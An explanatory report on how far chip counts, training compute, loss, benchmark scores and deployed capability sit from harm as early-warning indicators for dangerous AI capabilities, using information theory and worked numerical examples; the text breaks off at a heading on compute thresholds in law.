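# Causal distance between input indicators and dangerous AI capabilities

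## What is an early-warning indicator, and where does each one sit between chips and harm?

An early-warning indicator is something measurable that tends to change before an event people want to prevent or prepare for. Seismologists, epidemiologists and bank supervisors have used such indicators for decades, and AI risk researchers began building their own more recently. These researchers mostly want warning of dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of an AI model that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A government that learns of such an ability months ahead can test the model, press for safeguards or warn the people who would have to defend against it.

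One can look for warning signs at almost any stage of an AI model's production and use, from the sale of computer chips to what customers and criminals do with the finished system. The usual view is that earlier signs give more notice but reveal less about what is coming. Judging whether that is true requires defining a few terms that writers on the subject often use loosely.

### Five terms and a pan of oil

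Suppose someone has left a pan of oil on a lit stove. The *target event* is the one the household wants to be warned about, a fire that damages the house. The *indicator* is the density of smoke in the air, and an alarm sounds when it passes a set level. *Lead time* is the time between the signal and the target event, perhaps two minutes. *Specificity* is how precisely someone can infer from the signal what will happen, in which domain and how soon. People who hear the alarm know that something nearby is burning, but not whether it is oil or toast. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of cases without the target event in which the indicator signals anyway. If the alarm sounds on 6 of 300 evenings without a fire, the rate is 2 percent.

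That 2 percent is easy to misread. If the house had one real fire over the same stretch and the alarm caught it, six of its seven alarms were still false, because evenings without a fire vastly outnumber evenings with one. (Statisticians also use "specificity" for the other 98 percent, which has nothing to do with narrowness.)

A kitchen could also have a device that beeps whenever a burner has been on for ten minutes with nobody in the room. It measures something further *upstream*, nearer the causes, so it would beep well before any smoke appeared. It would also beep when someone left soup to simmer, and it would miss a fire that started in the toaster. The toaster fire takes an *alternative pathway*, a route to the target event that does not pass through what the indicator measures. The smoke detector is *downstream* of both the stove and the toaster, so it catches fires from either.

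*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "key risk indicator" from other industries. It means a measurable signal that stands in for a risk, such as a model's performance on a specific task. Each indicator has a threshold, and a developer whose model reaches it must have safeguards of a stated strength. The paper suggests setting the threshold by surveying experts, for instance on which cybersecurity task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Running the test is easier than setting the threshold, which depends on expert judgement about everything that lies between the test and the crime.

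Lead time can also be zero or negative, and for the most direct tests of AI models it tends to be. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a small mathematical model of this. They put every danger on a single scale, $y$. An AI model's true level at time $t$ is $y_t$, the threshold of concern is $y^*$, and $r(y)$ is the sensitivity of the available tests at each level. No test can find an ability the AI model lacks. The probability that testers have noticed the crossing is then

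$$1-\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

At the moment of crossing, $y_t = y^*$, the integral is zero, and so is the probability of detection. With a constant sensitivity $k$, the AI model will on average be $1/k$ past the threshold before the tests register it. A test aimed directly at the target event can therefore confirm it but not forecast it. To gain lead time, testers must set the alarm at a lower level and accept that some of the models that trigger it will take years to reach the threshold or never reach it. The single scale is a strong assumption, for which Bova and colleagues claim only tentative support, but the point about direct tests holds without it.

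### The chain, one stage at a time

Training a large model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which differ in speed. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, therefore converts them into a common unit, the "H100-equivalent". It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's cumulative stock has passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

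Chips become training compute only after a company has installed them, powered them and assigned them to a training run, and many go to other uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that, at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold, 16 million of them were running, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. The companies that train models also split their chips between research, training and inference (running finished models for users), and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* tries to estimate that split from outside.

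Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train one model. It is the product of the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, working at 30 percent of their peak for 90 days, perform about $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is well above the $10^{25}$ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

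A training run uses those operations to adjust the model's parameters (billions of numbers or more) so that the model predicts text better. Training loss measures how badly it still predicts. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln p_i$ nats per token, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 13.5 percent, and a loss of 1.8 means 16.5 percent.

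At this point the chain is no longer a simple line of causes. The trained parameters produce both a low text-prediction loss and any working malware the model writes, so the loss is a measurement from which one tries to infer the model's other behavior, not a cause of it. Benchmark scores are measurements of the same kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, usually scored as the percentage the model gets right. Developers commonly train a model further after watching the loss and before running the benchmarks, so the two measurements are not of quite the same model.

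Deployed capability is what a model can do in realistic use, with its tools, surrounding software and running budget. It has no standard unit. Researchers report success rates on realistic tasks, or *uplift*, which is how much more a person or group can achieve with the system than without it. Engineering, by the developer or anyone else with access, turns a benchmarked model into a capable deployed one.

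Harm comes last in the chain and is measured in deaths or money lost, usually per year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. According to the paper, AI risk estimates in that form are still highly unreliable. Between a capable model and a harmful event, much depends on factors outside the model, including how many malicious people want to use it, how competent they are and how well the rest of society has prepared.

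### Who can see each stage, and when

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom and written by a working group, uses "determination time" for the point at which a quantity first becomes measurable. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, because it has to budget for it. Evaluation results are available only after development, and downstream impact can be measured only after deployment. By then it is too late for some requirements. A regulator can hardly expect a developer to have governed its training data in a certain way if the model crosses the relevant threshold only once the public is using it.

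Outsiders see the indicators in a different order. Chip companies publish earnings every quarter, and Epoch AI estimates chip sales from those reports, analyst estimates and press coverage, with 90 percent intervals that mostly span a factor of about two. Data centers are harder to hide, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that tracks their construction through satellite images and public permits. Outsiders see less of the training itself. A cloud company that hosts a training run may know its size, but the loss curve normally stays with the developer, except in fully open projects such as EleutherAI's Pythia.

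Near the harm end of the chain, the developer can lack information about how its model is used. Once it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run a copy, and the companies that host the files or answer the queries know more about use than the developer does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers disclose, developers scored lowest on downstream impact, averaging 15 percent.

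| Stage | Typical unit | When the developer can know | When outsiders can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | H100-equivalents | On ordering them | After quarterly earnings, to within a factor of about two |
| Data centres | Megawatts; construction milestones | At the planning stage | During construction, from images and permits |
| Training compute | FLOP | Before the run, from its budget | Usually after release, as an estimate; a cloud host may know sooner |
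| Training loss | Nats per token | Throughout the run | Usually never |
| Benchmark scores | Percent correct | On first testing the model | At release, or earlier for testers with access |
| Deployed capability | Task success rate; uplift | During internal use | After release |
| Harm | Deaths; money per year | After the event, often from others | After the event |

How early an indicator is depends on who can see it. A developer sees training loss months before anyone uses the model. A government without access to the developer's systems cannot see training loss, and it gets benchmark scores and its first experience of the deployed system at almost the same time, when the model is released. Before then, it has little to go on besides chips and buildings. Some of the apparent trade-off between early and precise warning therefore comes from limited access, which a law or a contract could change.

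### What the claim asserts

The claim is that, for a given target event and observer, an indicator further upstream gives an earlier signal but leaves more uncertainty about what will happen. Koessler and colleagues come close to saying this. They argue that companies and regulators can measure and forecast training compute early in development, but that it is "even further removed from risk than model capabilities", which are themselves an imperfect proxy. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff at the downstream end, where statistics on how people use a released model may measure risk well but be hard to collect. These are reasoned judgements about the ordering, and they don't measure how much certainty is lost at each step.

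An indicator can be vague about which capability will emerge, when it will emerge, or how harmful it will be, and it can do badly on one of these and well on another. Chip orders are most obviously vague about capability, since a large order is as compatible with a cheaper chatbot as with a model that finds flaws in banking software. Timing is more mixed. A construction schedule can fix the opening of a data centre to within a few months, but nobody can say when a model trained there will acquire a given ability. Vagueness about harm persists furthest down the chain. A good test of hacking skill leaves little doubt about the domain but gives very little indication of whether anyone will lose money.

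A prediction that some model will show some dangerous ability within ten years is so broad that it can hardly fail, so alarms that support it will rarely count as false. The false-alarm rates of a compute threshold and a hacking test can therefore be compared only if both are supposed to warn of the same event.

Distance along the causal chain is also different from distance in time. Building a data centre is roughly one causal link, but a slow one. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported, from Epoch's data, that going from construction to operation takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years. New chip plants also take several years, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out. By contrast, a criminal group could use a model's parameters within days of a developer publishing them, and those days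 would include several decisions that nobody could have forecast. Construction delays therefore give warning time with fairly little loss of precision, though there is some, since better training methods can arrive in the meantime and change what the same chips can achieve.

Causal distance is best understood as how many uncertain links lie between an indicator and the target event, and how uncertain each link is. Five near-certain steps may add up to less causal distance than one step that depends on a stranger's intentions. Counting all the links is not enough to measure it, because anyone can divide the chain more finely. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), for example, divides the capability stage into "precursory capabilities", skills a model needs before it can perform some more dangerous action, and orders them by how close they are to catastrophe.

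### An indicator list that mixes the stages

Lists of AI indicators seldom separate these positions. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) recommends that decision-makers watch five indicators. It is a review from RAND, an American policy research organisation, of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models wrote most of the draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.) Compute investment, which includes the cost of training runs, is at the top of the chain. "Fluid intelligence" means scores on reasoning benchmarks that resist memorisation, and "sensitive capabilities" covers evaluations in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The share of AI research that AI systems carry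 out belongs with deployed capability. "Economic utility", meaning productivity gains and the depth of adoption, is further down.

The list suits its purpose because each item bears on a different dispute among forecasters; compute investment, for example, bears on whether larger training runs will keep producing gains. It would be confusing as a set of alarms, because a jump in training costs and a jump in productivity would call for different responses on different schedules. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating the items as "trip wires" for automatic responses. They note that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and experts argue about their significance once a system crosses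 them.

A table elsewhere in the review rates the robustness of common signals, meaning how consistent and independent each one is. Compute trends and capital investment get "high", while forecasts of economic impact get "low". According to a note under the table, the ratings do not cover accuracy about specific timelines, so they do not show that upstream signals give better warning. The table also describes compute as "necessary but not sufficient for capability".

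Sarma and colleagues do suggest two looser triggers that would make planners revisit their assumptions: AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. Both are far more specific than a count of chips, but they are far enough downstream that a planner who waited for them might lose most of the lead time.

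## Why would each causal step make a warning less precise?

When a company orders 100,000 chips, it often has not decided what to train on them, how to refine the result or whom to sell it to. The people who will misuse the model may not have heard of the company yet. The standard argument, from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), is that training compute correlates with a model's loss, loss with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so compute is only a very crude proxy for risk.

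That reasoning conflates three problems that weaken a warning in different ways: causal links are noisy, other routes can lead to the same event, and one input can have many outcomes.

### Noise, other routes and other outcomes

Two developers who each use $10^{26}$ FLOP can end up with models of very different ability because one had better data or better engineers. Much also depends on refinement after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite earlier estimates that this refinement can be equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times more compute. The next causal step starts from that range of abilities and adds its own variation. If the variations are unrelated, their variances add up, so a forecast from the start of the chain has to allow for all of them.

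Alternative pathways cause a different error, the missed event. Someone can train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of the large model's skill with far less compute. An indicator upstream of the point where such a route joins the chain gives no signal, as with the toaster fire. The chain also forks, since the same large training run might produce a tutor, a coding assistant or a capable hacker. A fork downstream of the indicator leads to a signal without an event.

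An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two errors. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, and 50 of them exceed a compute threshold. Ten of the 1,000 can break into a well-defended company network. Eight of these are above the threshold, and two are small models that learned from larger ones. The threshold misses two of the ten capable models. It also flags 42 of the 990 models that lack the skill, a false-alarm rate of 4.2 percent. Even so, as with the smoke alarm, most of its alarms are false (42 of 50, or 84 percent). Lowering the threshold enough to catch the two small models would also flag hundreds of harmless ones.

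A hacking test catches all ten if it works, because it detects the skill however a model acquired it. Moving an indicator downstream past a junction removes the misses that the junction caused, and moving it past a fork removes that fork's false alarms. The test still flags models that no criminal ever uses. Koessler and colleagues noticed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and rarely how likely that was. They warned that this can make thresholds overly restrictive, which here would mean false alarms at the last fork.

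Forks in the causal chain also explain why upstream signals give little information about domain. A yes-or-no compute threshold provides at most one bit of information, but identifying one of eight equally likely dangerous abilities takes three. Even if compute perfectly predicted general ability, it would not show which dangerous ability a model had.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory, the mathematics of signals and noise, has a theorem that makes the argument exact. It uses a quantity called mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning $X$ reduces one's uncertainty about $Z$:

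$$I(X;Z)=\sum_{x,z}p(x,z)\,\ln\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}.$$

The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is zero when $X$ and $Z$ are independent. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, as training loss is. Catt (2026) applies it to forecasting in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Whatever statistical method the forecaster uses, seeing $X$ can lower the average penalty by at most $I(X;Z)$, compared with knowing only how often each outcome occurs.

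Now suppose that $X$ affects $Z$ only through $Y$. Chips, for example, might affect harm only through what the deployed model can do. Then anyone who already knows $Y$ learns nothing further about $Z$ from $X$, and the data processing inequality follows:

$$P(Z\mid X,Y)=P(Z\mid Y)\quad\Rightarrow\quad I(X;Z)\le I(Y;Z).$$

In words, $X$ carries no more information about $Z$ than $Y$ does. An introductory text, *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), derives this from the chain rule for mutual information, which allows one to split what $X$ and $Y$ jointly reveal about $Z$ in two ways:

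$$I(Y;Z)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(Y;Z\mid X).$$

The term $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ is the information $X$ adds about $Z$ once $Y$ is known, and by assumption it is zero. The other conditional term, $I(Y;Z\mid X)$, cannot be negative, so $I(Y;Z)$ is at least as large as $I(X;Z)$. That term is also the information one loses by watching chips instead of the deployed model, since it measures what one would still learn from the model after counting the chips.

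The data-processing inequality alone allows a link to lose no information. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys results showing that a noisy link normally loses some, and bounds how much can get through. If a link passes on a yes or no and gets it wrong with probability $\delta$, at most a fraction $(1-2\delta)^2$ of the information survives. With a 5 percent error rate, that is 81 percent for one link and about 43 percent for four in a row.

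Sober and Steel's *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2013) gives a two-state example of the same decay, expressed as a ratio of probabilities. In one step, a system in state 0 stays there with probability 96 percent, and a system in state 1 moves to state 0 with probability 2 percent. If state 0 means "alarm" at the start and "event" at the end, the event is 48 times as likely after an alarm as without one. After five such steps, the probabilities are 82 and 9 percent, a ratio of about nine, so the alarm is still useful evidence but much weaker.

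### The conditions

Sober and Steel point out that the inequality is a mathematical truth, but whether a given system meets its conditions is an empirical question. Several of those conditions are doubtful for AI.

The weakest point is the assumption that chips affect capability only through training compute. Companies also use chips to run models, and a company with more chips can run more copies or let each copy work longer on a problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how developers get extra capability this way, through repeated attempts, longer reasoning and "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and memory. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only $10^{24}$ in one that uses more compute each time it runs. A chip count can therefore add information about capability even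 when the training compute is known.

Ansari also calls the proposition that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That seems right, but compute could still correlate strongly with capability without determining it, so the existence of other routes to capability doesn't show how much the signal has weakened.

The inequality also compares $X$ alone with $Y$ alone. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* states that information shrinks "in the absence of additional information sources". A forecaster who knows a company's chip orders and its product plans may do better than one who knows only a benchmark score.

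The result also doesn't rank indicators that belong to different chains. Sober and Steel study what living species reveal about their ancestors. Two descendants of a recent ancestor reveal at least as much about that ancestor as about the more ancient one it came from. But if the ancient ancestor has a hundred living descendants, most of them on other branches, the hundred together can reveal more about it than about the recent one. In a roughly similar way, the world's chip stock supplies many AI developers, so it may be a better guide than a thorough test of one company's model to whether *any* model will soon have some ability.

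The inequality concerns position on the chain, so a forecast can improve with distance in time. In Catt's example of a process with a yearly cycle, today's value gives 0.14 nats of information about next month's value, about 0.0004 nats about the value six months ahead, and 0.49 nats about the value a year ahead. The inequality still holds because the value in six months does not contain all the past information relevant to the value in twelve.

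### Five links, each correlated at 0.9

In an invented example, a causal chain has five links, running from chips through training compute, training loss, the skill behind a benchmark score and deployed capability to harm. Each stage has mean 0 and variance 1, and equals 0.9 times the previous stage plus independent random noise. The correlation between any two stages is then the product of the correlations across the links between them. Chips correlate with harm at $0.9^5 = 0.59$, and the benchmarked skill correlates with harm at $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

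| Stage | Links to harm | Correlation with harm | Forecast error, as a share of the error without any signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5 | 0.59 | 81% |
| Training compute | 4 | 0.66 | 75% |
| Training loss | 3 | 0.73 | 68% |
| Benchmarked skill | 2 | 0.81 | 59% |
| Deployed capability | 1 | 0.90 | 44% |

The last column is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.59, someone who uses the chip count to forecast harm still has 81 percent of the error of someone with no information. For variables of this kind, mutual information in nats is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$, which gives 0.21 for chips and 0.53 for the benchmarked skill. Catt uses the same formula for a series in which each month depends only on the month before, and there too the correlation shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

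The 0.59 figure depends on three assumptions. One is that the noise at each link is unrelated to the noise at the others. If rich developers buy more chips and also hire better engineers, chips carry information about the later links too, and their correlation with harm is above 0.59. If developers who are short of chips compensate by working harder on their methods, the correlation is below 0.59.

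The example also leaves out any second route from chips to harm. If harm depends on both deployed capability and the number of chips available to run the model, with a weight of 0.5 on each in standard units, chips correlate with harm at $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.66 = 0.83$, and the benchmarked skill at $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.73 = 0.81$. Chips become the better predictor because part of their effect on harm now bypasses the benchmarked skill.

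The remaining assumption is that each link is linear. *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) contains a proof that effects multiply along a chain when the last link is linear, and counterexamples in which every link is positive but the end-to-end association is not. Suppose extra chips make results steadier. Without them, 80 percent of models score 45 on a hacking scale and 20 percent score 95, for an average of 55. With them, every model scores 70. If only models above 90 can do damage, the extra chips raise the average score but cut the share of dangerous models from 20 percent to zero. Harm often has such thresholds, so a signal that predicts averages well may be a poor predictor of dangerous extremes.

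### When the downstream test is a poor one

The data processing inequality ranks the causal stages themselves, which nobody observes directly. A benchmark score measures a skill, with errors from ambiguous questions, leaked answers or a marking scheme that rejects correct work. The score is not itself a cause of harm, so the inequality doesn't rank it above a signal from further upstream.

Suppose the score correlates at 0.8 with the true skill. Its correlation with harm then falls from 0.81 to $0.81 \times 0.8 = 0.65$, which is below training loss at 0.73. In this example, the score predicts harm better than an exact reading of the loss only if it correlates with the skill at more than 0.9, and better than an exact count of the chips only if it correlates at more than 0.73. Upstream quantities have measurement errors too. Outsiders know chip sales only to within a factor of about two, so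 0.59 overstates how well a government could predict harm from them. But errors in a FLOP count come mostly from arithmetic and disclosure, whereas the error in a hacking test comes from uncertainty about what to test.

Measurement error also distorts thresholds that people set from past data. Random error in a test score flattens the fitted line between score and harm. If the correlation between score and skill is 0.8, the fitted slope is $0.8^2 = 64$ percent of the true one. The threshold still works as long as everyone keeps using the same test. But if someone builds a better test and keeps the old threshold, the harm at that score is greater than the old line predicted, and the alarm comes too late. Medicine has had related trouble with surrogate endpoints, which are laboratory values used in place of patient outcomes.

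### Five delays

Correlations concern how much harm to expect, but a warning should also help predict when it will happen, so the second example gives each link a delay. The delays average 12, 6, 3, 6 and 12 months, with standard deviations of 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12 months. The averages add up, and if the delays are independent, so do their variances (the squares of the standard deviations). The total delay from chips to harm therefore averages 39 months, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9+16+36+81+144} = 16.9$ months.

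| Signal | Delay to the next stage (months) | Lead time to harm (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Company orders chips | 12 ± 3 | 39 ± 16.9 |
| Training run begins | 6 ± 4 | 27 ± 16.6 |
| Loss reaches its final level | 3 ± 6 | 21 ± 16.2 |
| Model passes the benchmark | 6 ± 9 | 18 ± 15.0 |
| Deployed system has the ability | 12 ± 12 | 12 ± 12.0 |

Waiting for the benchmark gives up 21 months of lead time and narrows the uncertainty by less than two months. The last two links account for 79 percent of the variance, and that variance remains whether the signal is a chip order or a benchmark. Relative to lead time, the chip order is the more precise signal, with an uncertainty of 43 percent against 83 percent for the benchmark.

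Counting links would have suggested the opposite, since five uncertain steps should make a warning much less precise than two. If the order of the standard deviations is reversed, so that the early links vary the most, counting links gives the right answer. The uncertainty for chips is still 16.9 months, but the benchmark's drops to 5 months, so waiting for the benchmark becomes worthwhile.

Construction schedules are more regular than criminals' decisions, which suggests that for AI, as in the table, the noise enters late in the causal chain. This is a guess about the shape of the chain, and the numbers are made up.

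The table covers only cases in which the harm occurs, so it omits chip orders that lead to nothing and harms that come by another route. A delay cannot be negative, so one with an average of 3 months and a standard deviation of 6 must be short most of the time and occasionally very long, which "plus or minus" hides. The table also assumes that the delays are independent. If a shortage of electricity or money tends to slow everything down together, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of delays, the uncertainty grows to 26.9 months for a warning based on chips and 18.2 months for one based on the benchmark. If developers hurry to make up lost time, the delays partly cancel and the early signals become more precise.

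### Links that change and signals that people hide

Both examples assume that someone has estimated the links from past cases and that the links haven't changed since. A change in one link affects only the indicators upstream of it. If the correlation between training compute and training loss drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the correlation between chips and harm falls from 0.59 to 0.39, and the correlation between training compute and harm falls from 0.66 to 0.44. The correlations with harm for training loss and the indicators downstream of it stay the same. An indicator further upstream depends on more links, so it has more ways to go out of date.

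A fixed compute threshold can fail even when compute still correlates with capability. If training methods improve every year, models trained with more compute may still be the more capable ones in any given year, while the compute needed for a dangerous ability keeps falling. A threshold that caught every dangerous model when legislators set it will then miss more of them each year. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists better algorithms, distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and greater use of compute when running models among the developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete, but it still considers some threshold necessary. Heim and Koessler expected in 2024 that the link between compute and risk would weaken gradually rather than break, which would give regulators time to adjust. Gradual change is also easy to overlook, because no single year's data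 look alarming.

Delays change too, and a shorter delay removes a larger share of the lead time from downstream signals. If attackers learn to exploit a newly capable system in 3 months instead of 12, the lead time from chips falls from 39 months to 30, and the lead time from the benchmark falls from 18 months to 9.

Deliberately hiding a signal does more damage than random noise of the same size, because the errors fall on the dangerous cases. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 models can break into a company network. If the developers of five of those ten hold their hacking scores just under the regulator's threshold, the test misses half of the dangerous models. The correlation between score and skill across all 1,000 models would hardly change, so a regulator who checked only the correlation would not notice the problem.

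Heim and Koessler argue that this kind of evasion is easier downstream. A developer might lower a benchmark score without much effect on what the model can do, but cutting training compute makes the model worse if the algorithms stay the same. Cloud companies can also verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. Near the end of the chain, criminals conceal which models they use and which attempts failed. This leaves few past cases for estimating the last link, which accounts for half of the variance in the example with delays.

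## What can chips and training compute reveal before a model exists?

The number of chips a company has limits the size of its next training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If each has a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second and achieves 30 percent of it, a 90-day training run on all of them would use about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

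No company uses its chips that way. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). Final training runs, which produce the released models, take only a small part of the R&D half. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took 9.6 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The estimates are 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the R&D compute spending goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models that are never released.

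A tenth of a half is a twentieth, which brings the 90-day figure for OpenAI down to about $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The calculation is rough because it combines shares from two different years and treats shares of spending as shares of operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. A company can also move all its chips from experiments into one big run. Even an exact count of OpenAI's chips would therefore leave the size of its next training run uncertain by a factor of about 20.

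Chip sales also show who bought the chips, but often not who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. SpaceX builds data centres for its own AI lab and rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

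Estimates of compute growth also depend on the unit used. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured by 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity. Chip sales are still a good guide to the general pace. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, steadily enough to forecast the industry's total compute a year or two ahead.

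### A larger budget and a smaller run

Each whole-number generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to be trained on about 100 times more compute than the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP for its main training run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

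Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how OpenAI used its compute. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Most developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance from $20 million and $2 million.

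That explains why a smaller run could be enough, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes longer, uses more compute for experiments, and requires high-quality data that somebody has to design and collect. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 for well over a year. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

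Anyone who judged GPT-5 by the size of its final training run would have thought it was a step backwards. R&D spending is further upstream, but it correctly indicated an improvement. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because spending on experiments improves a model in ways that don't depend on the size of its final run. Most of the R&D budget contributes to capability this way.

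Epoch AI also predicted that "GPT-6" would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be large enough to add noticeably to the total. Eleven months later, in September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it came from the company's largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs (AI chips) in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The prediction therefore seems to have been right, but this is only one success, and the size of the increase is somewhat uncertain because a FLOP figure can't be calculated from a chip count without the length of the run.

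### How much accuracy comes with ten times the compute?

The next link runs from training compute to what the model can do. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compares models' estimated training compute with their scores on two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing scores 25 percent. Most models trained with less than $10^{24}$ FLOP did little better than that, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a set of competition problems, it rose by about 17 points, but scores varied much more around the trend.

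Twelve points is a modest difference for ten times the compute, and better training can make up that difference. DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 all outperformed older models trained with the same amount of compute. Developers have tended to increase compute and improve their methods over the same years, so better methods probably account for some of the 12 points.

The regression leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. If these models scored well because of unusually large training runs, the true slope is steeper. If they scored well because of reasoning training, the scatter is wider than the chart shows and compute is a worse guide than it seems. GPT-5, where a smaller run produced the better model, makes the second possibility more likely.

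A newer estimate would help, but none of the ten latest entries that Epoch AI listed in late November 2026 updates the regression, and there may be too little data to do so. A reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which combines scores from nearly 40 benchmarks, attributed a gap in the index to FLOP figures being much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

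Compute predicts scores better when the training method stays the same. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so their methods can't have differed much. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow fitted a trend of benchmark scores against pre-training compute to these models and extended it to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored on the trend or slightly above it. This is one family and one extrapolation, but it suggests that a developer can forecast its own next model's scores from compute fairly well, while an outsider comparing companies can't.

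Training compute is a poor way to compare companies, even the leading ones. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs were growing fivefold a year, fast enough for a 56-fold increase over that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly beat its competitors.

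### Compute thresholds in law

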